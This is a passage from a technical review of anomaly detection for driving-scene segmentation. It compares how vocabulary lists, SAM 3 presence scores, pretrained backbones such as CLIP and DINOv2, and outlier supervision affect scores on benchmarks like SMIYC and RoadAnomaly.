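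Ming and colleagues had obtained a much higher average AUROC with the same 1,000 classes, 91.49% against 79.7% for CLIP's softmax score in Miller and colleagues' test. Ming and colleagues took their unknown images from other datasets. Miller and colleagues removed classes from the list, which made their test harder because a removed class's closest relatives usually stayed, such as dozens of other dog breeds when one breed was removed. A driving list of 19 classes has no close relative of a cow, so Ming and colleagues' test is probably the better guide to cows. Miller and colleagues' test is closer to the case of a caravan, because "truck" and "bus" are both on the driving list.

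Miller and colleagues also tested seven open-vocabulary object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them with words from the list. For each of 4,952 COCO images, they removed from the list every class that appeared in the image. At 95% recall, precision was between 5.9% and 21.9%, again with the best score for each detector. The detectors produced 20 to 300 wrong boxes per image, although most detectors had an extra vector meant to absorb background and unlisted objects.

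Those figures look worse than the classifiers', but they partly reflect how detectors work. Two of the seven output exactly 300 boxes per image on average, which suggests that they output a fixed number whatever the image contains. Miller and colleagues also note that detectors give many correct boxes low confidence. A threshold that keeps 95% of the correct boxes must therefore be very low, so it also keeps many incorrect ones. With a stricter threshold, the detectors did better than the classifiers, keeping up to 48.5% of their correct boxes at 95% precision.

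### Caravans, tires and file names

VL4AD made the same kind of error on road images when it took caravans for trucks on the SMIYC anomaly track. Zhong and colleagues corrected it by adding names of possible anomalies to the softmax. With K known classes and Q extra words, the class scores of each mask now add up to 1 over K + Q entries, but the anomaly score still uses only the first K:

u(x) = −max over k ≤ K of Σ_i s_i(x) · c_i(k)

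An extra word that fits the object takes probability away from the known classes, and the anomaly score rises. If the word fits nothing in the image, it has almost no effect. The method needs no example pictures and no retraining. The table gives AP and FPR95:

| Test set | Known words only | With names of anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| SMIYC anomaly track | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
| SMIYC obstacle track | 76.4 / 0.6 | 78.7 / 0.6 |
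| RoadAnomaly | 88.9 / 6.4 | 92.2 / 5.8 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 73.7 / 3.9 | 73.8 / 4.6 |

The fall in FPR95 from 82.4 to 3.3 is the clearest evidence on a road benchmark that a missing word can cause the failure.

But Zhong and colleagues took the words from the datasets' own file names. For the anomaly track, these were eleven words for animals plus "carriage", "trailer", "caravan" and "tractor". The result therefore measures how much a nearly perfect list helps, and nobody has such a list for the objects cars will encounter in the future. Zhong and colleagues suggest that traffic safety experts and accident statistics could supply the words in practice. This would probably work for caravans, which are common on European roads, but not for objects that nobody has thought of.

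The results on Lost and Found give some idea of what happens when the list doesn't match the objects. Zhong and colleagues tested on that dataset with the words from RoadAnomaly, including "cone", "boulder", "cardboard" and "tire". AP barely changed and FPR95 got slightly worse.

They also added one word at a time and divided RoadAnomaly into images that show the named object and images that do not. Each cell again gives AP and FPR95:

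| Added word | With the object, before | With the object, after | Other images, before | Other images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 94.8 / 3.6 | 97.1 / 3.1 | 72.7 / 7.9 | 71.5 / 7.6 |
| boulder | 89.0 / 14.7 | 89.0 / 12.5 | 89.9 / 4.0 | 90.3 / 4.6 |
| cardboard | 82.7 / 10.8 | 89.0 / 3.0 | 89.6 / 5.2 | 89.9 / 5.2 |
| cone | 62.6 / 9.1 | 69.1 / 5.6 | 90.2 / 5.2 | 90.7 / 5.9 |
| tire | 7.4 / 67.2 | 18.0 / 3.8 | 90.7 / 5.2 | 91.2 / 5.2 |

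Adding an object's name, such as "tire", to VL4AD's list of words generally improved results on images that show the object. On other images, the results changed by about one point in either direction, which was not statistically significant.

The vision-only detector of Hölle and colleagues marks tires incompletely, which suggests that words are not the whole problem. For VL4AD, though, words seem to be most of the problem, because the single word cut FPR95 from 67.2 to 3.8. AP rose only from 7.4 to 18.0, but that could be because tires fill so few pixels that even a small share of false alarms outnumbers them.

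General words reduce the need to predict which objects will appear. Adding "animal" alone raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 88.9 to 91.7, almost as much as the full list did. Zhong and colleagues also tried the names of objects that RbA uses for outlier supervision, which include "pizza", "toilet" and "banana" along with "cow", "zebra" and "bear". This list reached an AP of 91.8 and an FPR95 of 4.5, presumably because it includes animals.

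This approach is harder to apply to caravans. Adding "animal" takes little probability away from the 19 driving classes because none of them is an animal. A general word that covers caravans, such as "vehicle", also fits cars and trucks, so adding it would make ordinary traffic look anomalous.

### Longer lists and random words

Miller and colleagues found that as they added classes from WordNet to the ImageNet list, classifiers made more mistakes on known images and became worse at separating known images from unknown ones. The test was a step towards listing every noun in the language, which is an obvious remedy if a missing word causes the error. The new classes shared a grandparent in WordNet's hierarchy with an existing class but not a parent, so the added words were related to the old ones without being near-synonyms.

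The softmax explains part of this. Suppose a real truck has a similarity of 0.29 to "truck". One extra word with a similarity of 0.27 lowers the probability of "truck" to 88%, and five such words lower it to 60%. Unrelated nouns would lower it less, but they would also be less useful. "Caravan" helps with caravans because it is close to "truck", and that closeness also lowers the model's confidence on real trucks.

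Miller and colleagues also tried nonsense words. They generated random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and rejected an image as unknown if one of these was its best match. With 2,500 random strings, ImageBind's wrong answers in the second test fell from 50,000 to 22,872, and its precision at 95% recall, using the softmax score, rose from 52.8% to 66.1%. But its accuracy on known images fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. CLIP's precision rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%, while its accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.3%.

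Random strings are attractive because they require no knowledge of what might appear on the road. In some models, however, they mainly removed wrong answers that already had low confidence. This would be expected if a nonsense string seldom fits an object better than the name of a similar known class does. In the caravan example, "braxl" would need a similarity above 0.27 to replace "truck".

Miller and colleagues also drew random vectors directly, without the text encoder. Such vectors can easily make a system reject too much. With 100 of them, the detector Detic produced no wrong boxes in the second test, but its correct boxes in the first fell from 14,670 to 371. The effect of random words also varied widely between detectors. A hundred random words raised the precision of OV-DETR from 5.9% to 27.0%, with a modest loss in ordinary detection, but lowered the precision of ViLD from 7.5%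 to 2.7%.

Some researchers take the opposite approach and describe the expected anomalies in detail. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that gives OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, a list of phrases for real edge cases, including "a buckboard wagon traveling on a public road alongside vehicles". Such a phrase can help only if somebody has already thought of the buckboard wagon, so the test provides little evidence of whether the system would detect an object nobody had anticipated.

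### Rejecting the object or naming it automatically

A system could also keep the list unchanged and reject any object whose best match is poor. This needs no word for the anomaly, and VL4AD does it in its basic version. However, the caravan failure can still occur. If a caravan has a similarity of 0.27 to "truck" and a distant or partly hidden truck has 0.26, no similarity threshold can reject the caravan and accept the truck.

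Miller and colleagues found that raw similarity was the weakest of the confidence scores they tried on classifiers. For CLIP, it reached an AUROC of 72.2%, compared with 79.7% for softmax and 80.2% for entropy. Softmax and entropy compare the words on the list with one another, which evidently helps but also makes the result depend on which words are listed.

Rejection can still work well if it doesn't rely on text alone. The detector of He and colleagues combines text similarity with the confidence of a segmentation network. It uses no word for caravans, yet it reached an FPR95 of 3.5 on the anomaly track, nearly the same as VL4AD with "caravan" on its list. It also trains on outlier images, so it depends on example images instead of on someone anticipating the right words.

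Reichard and colleagues accept that no manual list can cover all anomalies and that too many labels harm the known classes. Clipomaly avoids part of this trade-off by choosing names for each image from a very large vocabulary. Nobody has to guess which objects will appear, but each object still needs a usable word in that vocabulary. A roughly correct name is enough for detection, so if the system labels a home-made farm machine "tractor", it still marks the machine as an anomaly.

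The number of names per image still matters. On RoadAnomaly, allowing several names instead of one lowered the tagging version's AP from 84.7 to 76.3 and raised its FPR95 from 14.9 to 27.2. When Reichard and colleagues supplied the true outlines of the anomalies, several names did better than one. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 64.5% against 63.5% with tagging, and 65.5% against 59.3% with a dictionary. Extra names therefore do harm mainly when the system has misjudged which region is unknown, because it then finds a name for something normal.

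This makes the dictionary version vulnerable at two steps. A caravan that looks like a truck may not stand out in the entropy map, and a lost box that fills 0.1% of the image can hardly influence the choice of candidate words, which depends on the whole image. The tagging version does not use the entropy map to choose its word, which may help explain why it performed well on the anomaly track.

### Asking about one class at a time

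The newest approach changes how a model compares words. SAM 3 accepts a short phrase and returns a mask for every object that fits it. It processes each phrase separately, so "truck" and "caravan" do not compete for a fixed total of probability. According to *SAM 3*, the score of each candidate object q is a product:

score(q) = P(phrase is present in the image) × P(q matches | phrase is present)

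A separate part of the network estimates the first factor from the whole image, so the candidates only need to locate the object. If the image shows a caravan and the phrase is "truck", the first factor might be 0.1. Even a well-placed candidate with a match of 0.9 then scores only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The model can reject "truck" without being given "caravan" as an alternative, which CLIP's softmax cannot do.

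This works only if the model can reject phrases that almost fit. Meta therefore trained it with hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are absent from the image but easy to confuse with what is there. Meta measured the effect with a correlation between predicted and actual presence, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In short training runs, the correlation was 0.44 without hard negatives, 0.62 with five per image and 0.68 with thirty. The full model reached 0.82, compared with 0.94 for human annotators.

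*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, September 2026) used these separate answers to check an ordinary object detector. The detector draws boxes and assigns each a known class, which SAM 3 then receives as a phrase. If SAM 3 finds an object of that class with a high enough score and an overlap of at least 0.2 with the box, the system accepts the object as known. Otherwise it marks the object as unknown. For example, if the detector labels an elephant "cow" and SAM 3 finds no cow there, the system flags the elephant without needing the word "elephant".

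They compared the method with RONIN, which redraws each object as its predicted class and checks how well the result matches the original. The table gives AUROC and FPR95. In this test, FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that the system accepts as known when it accepts 95% of the known ones:

| Known objects | Unknown objects | SAM3-O2D2 | RONIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (driving) | COCO | 98.5 / 4.6 | 92.9 / 26.0 |
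| BDD100K (driving) | OpenImages | 98.4 / 5.0 | 91.9 / 23.3 |
| Pascal-VOC (general) | COCO | 97.5 / 6.6 | 92.3 / 25.4 |
| Pascal-VOC (general) | OpenImages | 94.6 / 16.5 | 93.1 / 18.9 |

These are strong results for a method that needs no extra training and no names of anomalies. However, according to the labels, each test image contains only known or only unknown objects, so SAM 3 only has to determine whether the class appears anywhere in the image. In a more realistic test with both kinds of object in the same images, its FPR95 was 16.2, still far better than RONIN's 51.2.

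A larger gap is that the system never searches for objects the detector has missed. It only checks existing boxes, rather than prompting SAM 3 with all known classes and treating the rest of the scene as unknown. The detector produced no boxes in 37% to 76% of the images of unknown objects, depending on the datasets. Those images don't affect the scores, which count only detected objects. Görnhardt and colleagues did not test the method on road anomaly benchmarks, where such a miss would count as an error.

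SAM 3 can also confirm a wrong label. In one of the paper's examples, the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant" and SAM 3 accepted the label. This repeats the caravan error, but with a model that can reject a phrase.

Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, measured how common such errors are in traffic. They prompted SAM 3 with 13 phrases for the ten classes of nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, and checked whether a mask overlapped each of 134,565 labelled objects. An object counts as misnamed if only masks with the wrong name overlap it:

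| Class | Found with the right name | Misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 90.6% | 0.6% |
| Truck | 86.8% | 5.5% |
| Trailer | 79.5% | 9.7% |
| Motorcycle | 70.1% | 12.7% |
| Traffic cone | 72.1% | 13.7% |
| Construction vehicle | 57.5% | 19.2% |
| All ten classes | 84.2% | 3.3% |

The overall rate is low because cars and pedestrians dominate the data. The errors concentrate in classes that lie outside the 19 Cityscapes classes or close to their borders. In two examples, the list included "trailer", but SAM 3 gave a trailer's "truck" mask a score of 0.95 and its "trailer" mask a lower score. The table understates this confusion because a trailer with both masks counts as correctly named.

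SAM3-O2D2 would probably fail on the same objects. If its detector labelled one of these trailers "truck", SAM 3 would confirm the label with high confidence and the system would accept the trailer as known. More precise phrases might help. Deniz and Koçyiğit got better results for construction vehicles after adding "excavator" and "bulldozer", and replacing "person" with "pedestrian" stopped SAM 3 from outlining people on billboards. They could choose such phrases only because they knew which classes to look for.

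A wrong rejection could instead cause a false alarm for a known object if the system treats every rejection as a sign of an unknown one. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that one part of the model can locate a camouflaged object while a low presence score suppresses the detection. The paper's method, UNVEIL, estimates a concept's location separately from its presence and can return either a location map or "none".

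Newer models seem to make fewer errors of this kind. Among the six classifiers that Miller and colleagues tested, precision on the two-part test rose with accuracy, and SAM 3 is much better at recognising when a phrase matches nothing in the image after training on hard negatives. None of these works repeats the two-part test with SAM 3, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. One could check this directly by prompting SAM 3 with "truck" on the caravan images from the SMIYC anomaly track and counting how often it returns a mask.

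## How much of the improvement comes from broad pretraining

The best AP on the SMIYC anomaly track has risen from 85.5 in 2021 to about 96. Researchers began to apply foundation models during the same years, but broad pretraining may not account for the rise, because UNO has one of the highest scores and doesn't use CLIP, DINOv2 or SAM. It reached an AP of 96.1 and an FPR95 of 2.3 without training on outlier images.

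UNO's large network, strong decoder or extra street scenes in its training data could make up for its narrower pretraining, so its score doesn't rule out a benefit from broad pretraining. Measuring that benefit requires changing the pretrained model while keeping the rest of the detector the same. Only a few researchers have done this, and none of their experiments completely isolates the effect of pretraining.

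### What else differs between detectors

Comparing VL4AD with UNO reveals little about the effect of broad pretraining. VL4AD has the broader pretraining, but the two detectors also differ in almost every other respect. Without outlier images, VL4AD has higher AP than UNO on RoadAnomaly (88.9 against 82.4) but lower AP on the SMIYC anomaly track (82.5 against 96.1).

Detectors differ in their decoders. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) found in *On Advantages of Mask-Level Recognition for Outlier-Aware Segmentation* that predicting whole masks instead of single pixels helps a great deal, even in networks not fine-tuned to detect outliers. Their detector, EAM, predicts masks. Shoeb and colleagues report that five of the top seven methods on the benchmark they reviewed are based on the mask decoder Mask2Former. VL4AD also uses Mask2Former, but PixOOD and UEM, which build on DINOv2, score patches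 or pixels.

Model size also affects the scores. UNO, EAM and RbA use Swin-L, a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car. *Dual-Stream Adapters for Open-Set Segmentation in Driving Scenes* (Rai, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one detector in several sizes. The small version, with 23 million trainable parameters, had an average AP of 66.4 over several benchmarks, and the large version, with 133 million, had 86.4. Size had a smaller effect with SAM. When Zheng and colleagues refined RbA's anomaly maps with the small, medium and large versions of SAM, AP on RoadAnomaly was 89.7, 91.2 and 92.5. All three versions were trained on the same masks, so broader data cannot explain the differences.

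Detectors also differ in their training data. Hölle and colleagues point out that UNO and EAM train on street scenes from Mapillary Vistas as well as Cityscapes. The extra examples of normal roads could reduce false alarms on rare but normal surfaces such as wet cobblestones. When they train on outliers, UNO and EAM take the objects from ADE20K, which covers a wider range of classes than COCO. Hölle and colleagues used only Cityscapes and COCO to keep their comparison fair.

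Outlier supervision itself makes a considerable difference, as two detectors with published results for both settings show. The table, from Zhong and colleagues, gives the AP without and with outlier images:

| Test set | RbA | UNO |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 78.5 → 85.4 | 82.4 → 88.5 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 61.0 → 70.8 | 74.5 → 81.8 |
| SMIYC anomaly track | 86.1 → 90.9 | 96.1 → 96.3 |
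| SMIYC obstacle track | 87.8 → 91.8 | 89.0 → 93.2 |

Most of the gains are between 4 and 10 points, larger than the gap between many neighbouring leaderboard entries. The exception is UNO's gain on the anomaly track, which is only 0.2 points.

UNO's design may explain part of this. *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness* (Delić, 2024) introduced UNO as a detector that can learn with or without real outlier images. For driving scenes, Mask2Former's classifier normally has 20 outputs, one for each of the 19 known classes and one for masks that contain no object. UNO adds a 21st output for outliers. Its anomaly score combines this output with the network's uncertainty about the known classes.

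The extra output must be trained on examples of outliers. When real outlier images are unavailable, a normalizing flow, which is a type of generative model, can produce artificial ones. Rai and colleagues list UNO among the detectors that do this. "Without outlier supervision" therefore means different things for different detectors. Without real outlier images, UNO still learns a boundary between known and artificial unknown content, which VL4AD and PixOOD do not.

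### Replacing the encoder in VL4AD

Zhong and colleagues ran the most direct test of image-text pretraining. VL4AD's image encoder is ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on image-text pairs. The same architecture also exists in a version that learned to classify the images of ImageNet-22K. Zhong and colleagues combined this second version with a standard Mask2Former decoder and trained it on the same datasets in the same order, once with the encoder frozen and once with the encoder's weights free to change. They trained every variant with three random seeds. The figures after the ± sign are two standard deviations:

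| Encoder | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22K, unfrozen | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 31.8 ± 10.5 | 61.3 ± 7.9 | 10.7 ± 2.4 |
| ImageNet-22K, frozen | 62.9 ± 5.7 | 27.4 ± 2.1 | 41.8 ± 13.7 | 9.3 ± 2.5 |
| Image-text, frozen | 72.3 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 3.8 | 70.6 ± 2.7 | 9.1 ± 1.1 |
| Image-text, with merged classes | 75.9 ± 2.6 | 15.3 ± 1.5 | 74.5 ± 3.0 | 4.2 ± 0.7 |
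| Image-text, with several names per class | 86.1 ± 0.3 | 14.4 ± 2.7 | 70.4 ± 2.8 | 9.8 ± 0.6 |
| Image-text, with both | 88.9 ± 0.5 | 6.4 ± 2.1 | 73.7 ± 2.3 | 3.9 ± 0.2 |

On RoadAnomaly, replacing the frozen vision-only encoder with the other frozen encoder raised AP by 9.4 points. This is a little over a third of the finished detector's 26.0-point lead over the frozen vision-only version. Giving each known class several names added another 13.8 points, and merging the classes added 2.8.

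The exchange also worsened FPR95 from 27.4 to 43.8, far more than the spread between seeds can explain. The image-text detector ranked the anomalies higher overall, but it also gave high scores to much of the ordinary scenery. Giving each class several names lowered FPR95 to about 15, as did merging classes, and doing both lowered it to 6.4. The encoder's features were therefore good enough to avoid most of the false alarms, which came mainly from how the detector described and scored the known classes.

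The 9.4 points may understate what pretraining contributes. Giving each class several names helps only because CLIP's text encoder places "palm tree" and "bushes" near the right image regions. A network with 19 fixed outputs cannot use synonyms. If the gain from the names is also credited to image-text pretraining, its share rises to 23.2 of the 26.0 points. Another test by Zhong and colleagues supports counting the names this way. They took the class scores from the frozen encoder's raw features alone, keeping the names and merged classes, and AP on RoadAnomaly was still 85.5. The decoder's masks still depended on training on COCO and Cityscapes, but the knowledge of what the masks contained came from image-text pretraining.

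Merging classes does not depend on language, so a vision-only detector could also do it by adding up its probabilities for road, sidewalk and building. Zhong and colleagues also sorted the 19 classes into three groups at random, 100 times for each of three trained models. These random groups usually lowered the false positive rate, although groups based on meaning did better. They note that none of the detectors they compare with VL4AD merges its classes. Some of VL4AD's advantage in FPR95 over vision-only detectors may therefore come from merging, which those detectors could adopt.

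On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the apparent gain from pretraining depends on which ImageNet encoder is the baseline. Replacing the frozen ImageNet encoder with the image-text encoder raised AP by 28.8 points, and the two later additions brought only 3.1 more. But the frozen encoder did unusually badly on this set, and its results varied by 13.7 points in either direction. The unfrozen ImageNet encoder reached 61.3, which reduces the image-text encoder's lead to 9.3 points. The ranges for these two encoders also overlap slightly, since the unfrozen one could plausibly reach 69.2 and the image-text one could fall to 67.9.

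On each of the two test sets, the image-text encoder thus scores a little over 9 points of AP higher than the better of the two vision-only variants there. The improvement is moderate, similar in size to RbA's gain from outlier images. The data doesn't account for all of it, because changing the encoder also replaces an ordinary classifier with a comparison to text vectors.

The comparison also uses broadly pretrained models on both sides. ImageNet-22K includes many animals and vehicles, so it already covers many of the objects in RoadAnomaly. All the variants then trained on COCO, which also includes animals, before they trained on Cityscapes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making already broad pretraining broader. The gap might well be larger if the vision-only encoder had trained only on street scenes.

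The COCO training stage probably didn't put the vision-only detector at a disadvantage in the comparison. It could have done so by, for instance, teaching the detector to treat animals as ordinary content, but Zhong and colleagues also tried training on Cityscapes alone for 90,000 steps and saw no significant benefit.

### Replacing the backbone in other detectors

Nayal and colleagues ran a similar test with UEM, which scores each pixel by a likelihood ratio between outliers and known classes. They used three backbones in turn. One was Swin-B, which learned from labelled images, and the others were CLIP and DINOv2. They also measured the density of the known classes alone, a score that involves no outlier images. Together, these results show what the backbone and the outlier images each contribute. The table gives AP and FPR95:

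| Backbone | RoadAnomaly, no outliers | RoadAnomaly, outliers | Lost and Found, no outliers | Lost and Found, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 32.3 / 56.5 | 65.4 / 28.0 | 5.5 / 69.2 | 43.5 / 18.9 |
| CLIP | 50.7 / 34.7 | 87.8 / 10.8 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 55.8 / 4.1 |
| DINOv2 | 64.8 / 28.3 | 92.9 / 9.0 | 15.0 / 40.7 | 79.0 / 1.6 |

On RoadAnomaly, switching the backbone from Swin-B to DINOv2 raised AP by roughly 32 points, almost exactly as much as training Swin-B with outlier images did. Doing both nearly doubled the gain. On Lost and Found, the outlier images mattered far more than the backbone. Swin-B with them reached 43.5, while DINOv2 without them reached 15.0.

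These effects are much larger than the 9 points in VL4AD's test. One reason is that the density score of the known classes is a weak starting point, which leaves more room for improvement. Another is that UEM keeps every backbone frozen. The frozen ImageNet encoder did badly in VL4AD's test too, at least on Lost and Found.

Nayal and colleagues attribute the advantage of CLIP and DINOv2 to their larger and more diverse training data. The ranking of the three backbones only partly fits this explanation, because CLIP learned from almost three times as many images as DINOv2 but has a lower AP in every column. DINOv2's patch-level training and the street scenes in its data probably also help.

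Better segmentation of the known classes does not explain the results either. Mean IoU over the 19 Cityscapes classes was 81.6% for Swin-B, 77.8% for CLIP and 82.8% for DINOv2. CLIP was the worst of the three on known classes but still much better than Swin-B on anomalies. The pattern was the same in VL4AD's test, where the image-text encoder scored 77.1 on Cityscapes, below both vision-only variants, but had the highest AP on anomalies.

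To see whether DINOv2 would improve any detector, Nayal and colleagues also gave it to PEBAL and RbA, two older methods with outlier supervision. They kept each method's scoring function and outlier training but replaced the rest of the network with their own:

| Method | RoadAnomaly, original | RoadAnomaly, DINOv2 | Lost and Found, original | Lost and Found, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 45.1 / 44.6 | 93.0 / 7.1 | 58.8 / 4.8 | 51.1 / 2.9 |
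| RbA | 85.4 / 6.9 | 89.4 / 11.0 | 70.8 / 6.3 | 49.8 / 4.6 |
| UEM | not applicable | 92.9 / 9.0 | not applicable | 79.0 / 1.6 |

PEBAL's AP on RoadAnomaly more than doubled, and PEBAL with DINOv2 slightly outperformed UEM there. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a pretrained backbone can greatly improve a detector. On Lost and Found, PEBAL's FPR95 improved, but its AP fell by almost 8 points.

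RbA's results were mixed. On RoadAnomaly, AP improved by 4 points but FPR95 worsened by 4. On Lost and Found, FPR95 improved slightly but AP fell by 21 points. Unlike PEBAL, RbA also lost its Mask2Former decoder in the exchange, and Nayal and colleagues suspect that this is the cause. Mask2Former tends to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, and RbA's score relies on that behaviour. The experiment thus confirms that the decoder is important, but it doesn't show how RbA would perform with both DINOv2 and Mask2Former.

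With the same backbone, the three methods are within 4 points of one another on RoadAnomaly but almost 30 points apart on Lost and Found. This suggests that the choice of features matters more than the choice of score for anomalies such as cows and boulders. The rest of the detector still makes a large difference for small objects on the road, even with good features.

PEBAL and RbA retrain parts of the segmentation network on outliers, which reduces its accuracy on the known classes by at least one percentage point. Nayal and colleagues found this drop harder to control with DINOv2. UEM avoids the drop by keeping the network frozen.

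### Judging what an unfamiliar object means for driving

The tests so far measure whether a detector marks an object as unknown. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VOLA*, tested whether broad pretraining helps a network decide how to treat the object. Their system gives each pixel two ranks instead of a class. Drivability has seven ranks, from "no valid target" to the car's own lane. Vulnerability has five, which measure how bad a collision would be:

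| Rank | Vulnerability |
|---|---|
| 4 | People, cyclists and animals |
| 3 | Cars, trucks and buses |
| 2 | Walls and buildings |
| 1 | Light obstacles and roadside structures |
| 0 | Nothing to collide with |

VOLA has to place a cow in the same rank as a pedestrian, although no cow appears in its training scenes. It doesn't need to recognise the cow as unknown or find the word "cow" to do this.

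VOLA builds on Qwen3.5, a large language model that accepts images. Qwen3.5 turns each region of 32 by 32 pixels into a vector and passes the vectors through 32 layers. VOLA takes the vectors from layer 19, before the model produces any text, and a small decoder turns them into a detailed map of ranks. Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder on 3,752 frames from four towns in the driving simulator CARLA. For comparison, they trained four vision-only networks with ImageNet backbones on the same frames and ranks.

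They then tested all five on real anomalies from the SMIYC anomaly track. Recall here is the share of anomalous pixels that get the correct vulnerability rank, in percent:

| Network | Light obstacles | Vehicles | Animals and people | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLA | 38.3 | 92.3 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
| SegFormer | 17.7 | 83.8 | 69.6 | 57.1 |
| UperNet | 25.8 | 83.0 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 8.1 | 78.3 | 60.0 | 48.8 |
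| Mask2Former | 20.5 | 90.0 | 20.4 | 43.6 |

VOLA scores highest in every column, and its mean is 12.3 points higher than the best vision-only network's. On StreetHazards, which places unusual objects in simulated streets, it leads by 8.5 points (67.2 against 58.7). It has no such advantage on scenes with only familiar types of object. On Cityscapes, for example, Mask2Former's vulnerability map was slightly more accurate than VOLA's (81.5 against 80.4). We would expect this pattern if broad pretraining helps specifically with unfamiliar objects.

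The size of VOLA's advantage is harder to interpret because VOLA differs from the four vision-only networks in architecture as well as pretraining. Those four all start from ImageNet, but their means on SMIYC differ by up to 13.4 points, which is more than VOLA's lead over the best of them. SegFormer was the best of the four on SMIYC but the worst on StreetHazards. Architecture therefore matters about as much as pretraining.

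The SMIYC figures probably come from very few scenes too, because the anomaly track has only ten images with public labels. They also measure recall only on the anomalies, so a network that assigned the "animals and people" rank to half the road would not score any lower. A network that gave every anomaly the same rank, however, would have a mean of only 33.3%, because it would score 100% in one column and 0% in the other two.

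Zhang and colleagues also tested six image-text segmentation models without any training on the ranks. They prompted each model with a description of every rank and assigned each pixel the rank that matched best. The best of these models on SMIYC, LISA, had a mean recall of 53.9%, slightly below the 57.1% of SegFormer, which had much narrower pretraining but was trained on a few thousand labelled frames. Together with FC-CLIP's FPR95 of 74.2 on RoadAnomaly, this result suggests that a broadly pretrained model has to learn the task itself before its knowledge of objects becomes useful.

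Pretraining made no difference on a simpler test, in which Zhang and colleagues checked whether each network marked the anomalies as non-drivable. VOLA and the four vision-only networks all had a recall between 97.8% and 99.4% on SMIYC. The test is rather easy because much of a street scene is non-drivable, but the result shows that a network can avoid labelling a cow as free road without image-text pretraining. The prompted models did much worse, with 69.4% for LISA and 1.4% for CorrCLIP, which is based on CLIP.

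### Scores on the two SMIYC tracks

This table lists the AP and FPR95 of recent detectors on both tracks. Detectors marked "ImageNet" are vision-only networks, which are typically pretrained on that dataset. A dash means the comparison has no figure for that track.

| Detector | Pretrained model | Outlier images | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | ImageNet | Yes | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
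| UNO | ImageNet | No | 96.1 / 2.3 | 89.0 / 0.6 |
| SOTA-UEM | DINOv2 and SAM | Very likely | 95.8 / 2.5 | – |
| UEM, linear version | DINOv2 | Yes | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| VL-Anomaly | CLIP and a vision-only network | Yes | 95.1 / 3.5 | – |
| RbA | ImageNet | Yes | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
| FlowCLAS | DINO | Listed as no | 94.3 / 6.6 | – |
| Hölle and colleagues | DINOv2 | Yes | 94.2 / 5.8 | 91.1 / 0.2 |
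| EAM | ImageNet | Yes | 93.8 / 4.1 | 92.9 / 0.5 |
| Maskomaly | ImageNet | No | 93.4 / 6.9 | – |
| VL4AD, with names of anomalies | CLIP | Names only | 92.9 / 3.3 | 78.7 / 0.6 |
| Clipomaly | CLIP and a tagging network | No | 92.2 / 8.8 | – |
| VL4AD | CLIP | No | 82.5 / 82.4 | 76.4 / 0.6 |
| PixOOD | DINOv2 | No | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |

SOTA, a method by Zheng and colleagues, uses SAM to refine another detector's anomaly map, and in SOTA-UEM that map evidently comes from UEM. Reichard and colleagues list SOTA-UEM among the detectors that use no outlier data. This is almost certainly a mistake, because both UEM and SOTA train on COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes images. The entry is therefore not evidence that DINOv2 can replace outlier supervision. The refinement roughly halves UEM's FPR95 but adds little to its AP, which was already 95.6.

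Published scores for the same detector can differ by more than the gap between the top entries. Hölle and colleagues list an AP of 94.5 for RbA on the anomaly track, while Zhong and colleagues list 90.9. The scores may come from two versions of the detector, since Zheng and colleagues describe RbA with a smaller backbone than Shoeb and colleagues do.

The choice of images also causes confusion. For the version of SOTA that uses RbA's maps, Zheng and colleagues report 96.4 and 1.9 on the anomaly track, but Reichard and colleagues list its public leaderboard result as 93.9 and 7.9. The better figures probably come from the ten validation images. Zheng and colleagues' figure for RPL on the obstacle track (96.9) is also far above the official result that Hölle and colleagues list (85.9).

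With this much variation, the difference between UNO's 96.1 and SOTA-UEM's 95.8 means very little. Still, UNO's result shows that a detector can reach the top of the anomaly track without web-scale pretraining. On the obstacle track, RbA does about as well as UEM, also without a foundation model.

UNO's result as an argument against broad pretraining is weakened because UNO also has a large backbone, a mask decoder, extra street scenes from Mapillary Vistas and artificial outliers. UEM reached nearly the same AP on the anomaly track with a frozen backbone, no mask decoder and only Cityscapes and COCO. DINOv2 may therefore have replaced some of the training and network design that UNO depends on. This would reduce developers' work even if it didn't raise the best score.

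A foundation model does not guarantee a good result. Detectors that use DINOv2 score from 68.9 to 95.8 on the anomaly track, and those that use CLIP score from 82.5 to 95.1. The four best detectors that use either model all train on outlier images. Among detectors trained without outlier images, UNO and Maskomaly, which use no foundation model, score higher than Clipomaly, VL4AD and PixOOD, which do. FlowCLAS is the exception, if Reichard and colleagues are right that it uses no outlier data.

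## Whether the benchmark objects are rare in web data

A high score on cows and tractors shows that a detector can separate familiar objects from the 19 driving classes, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector can do the same for objects that rarely appear in pretraining data. How well a benchmark tests detection of those objects therefore depends on what its test set contains.

### What the test sets contain

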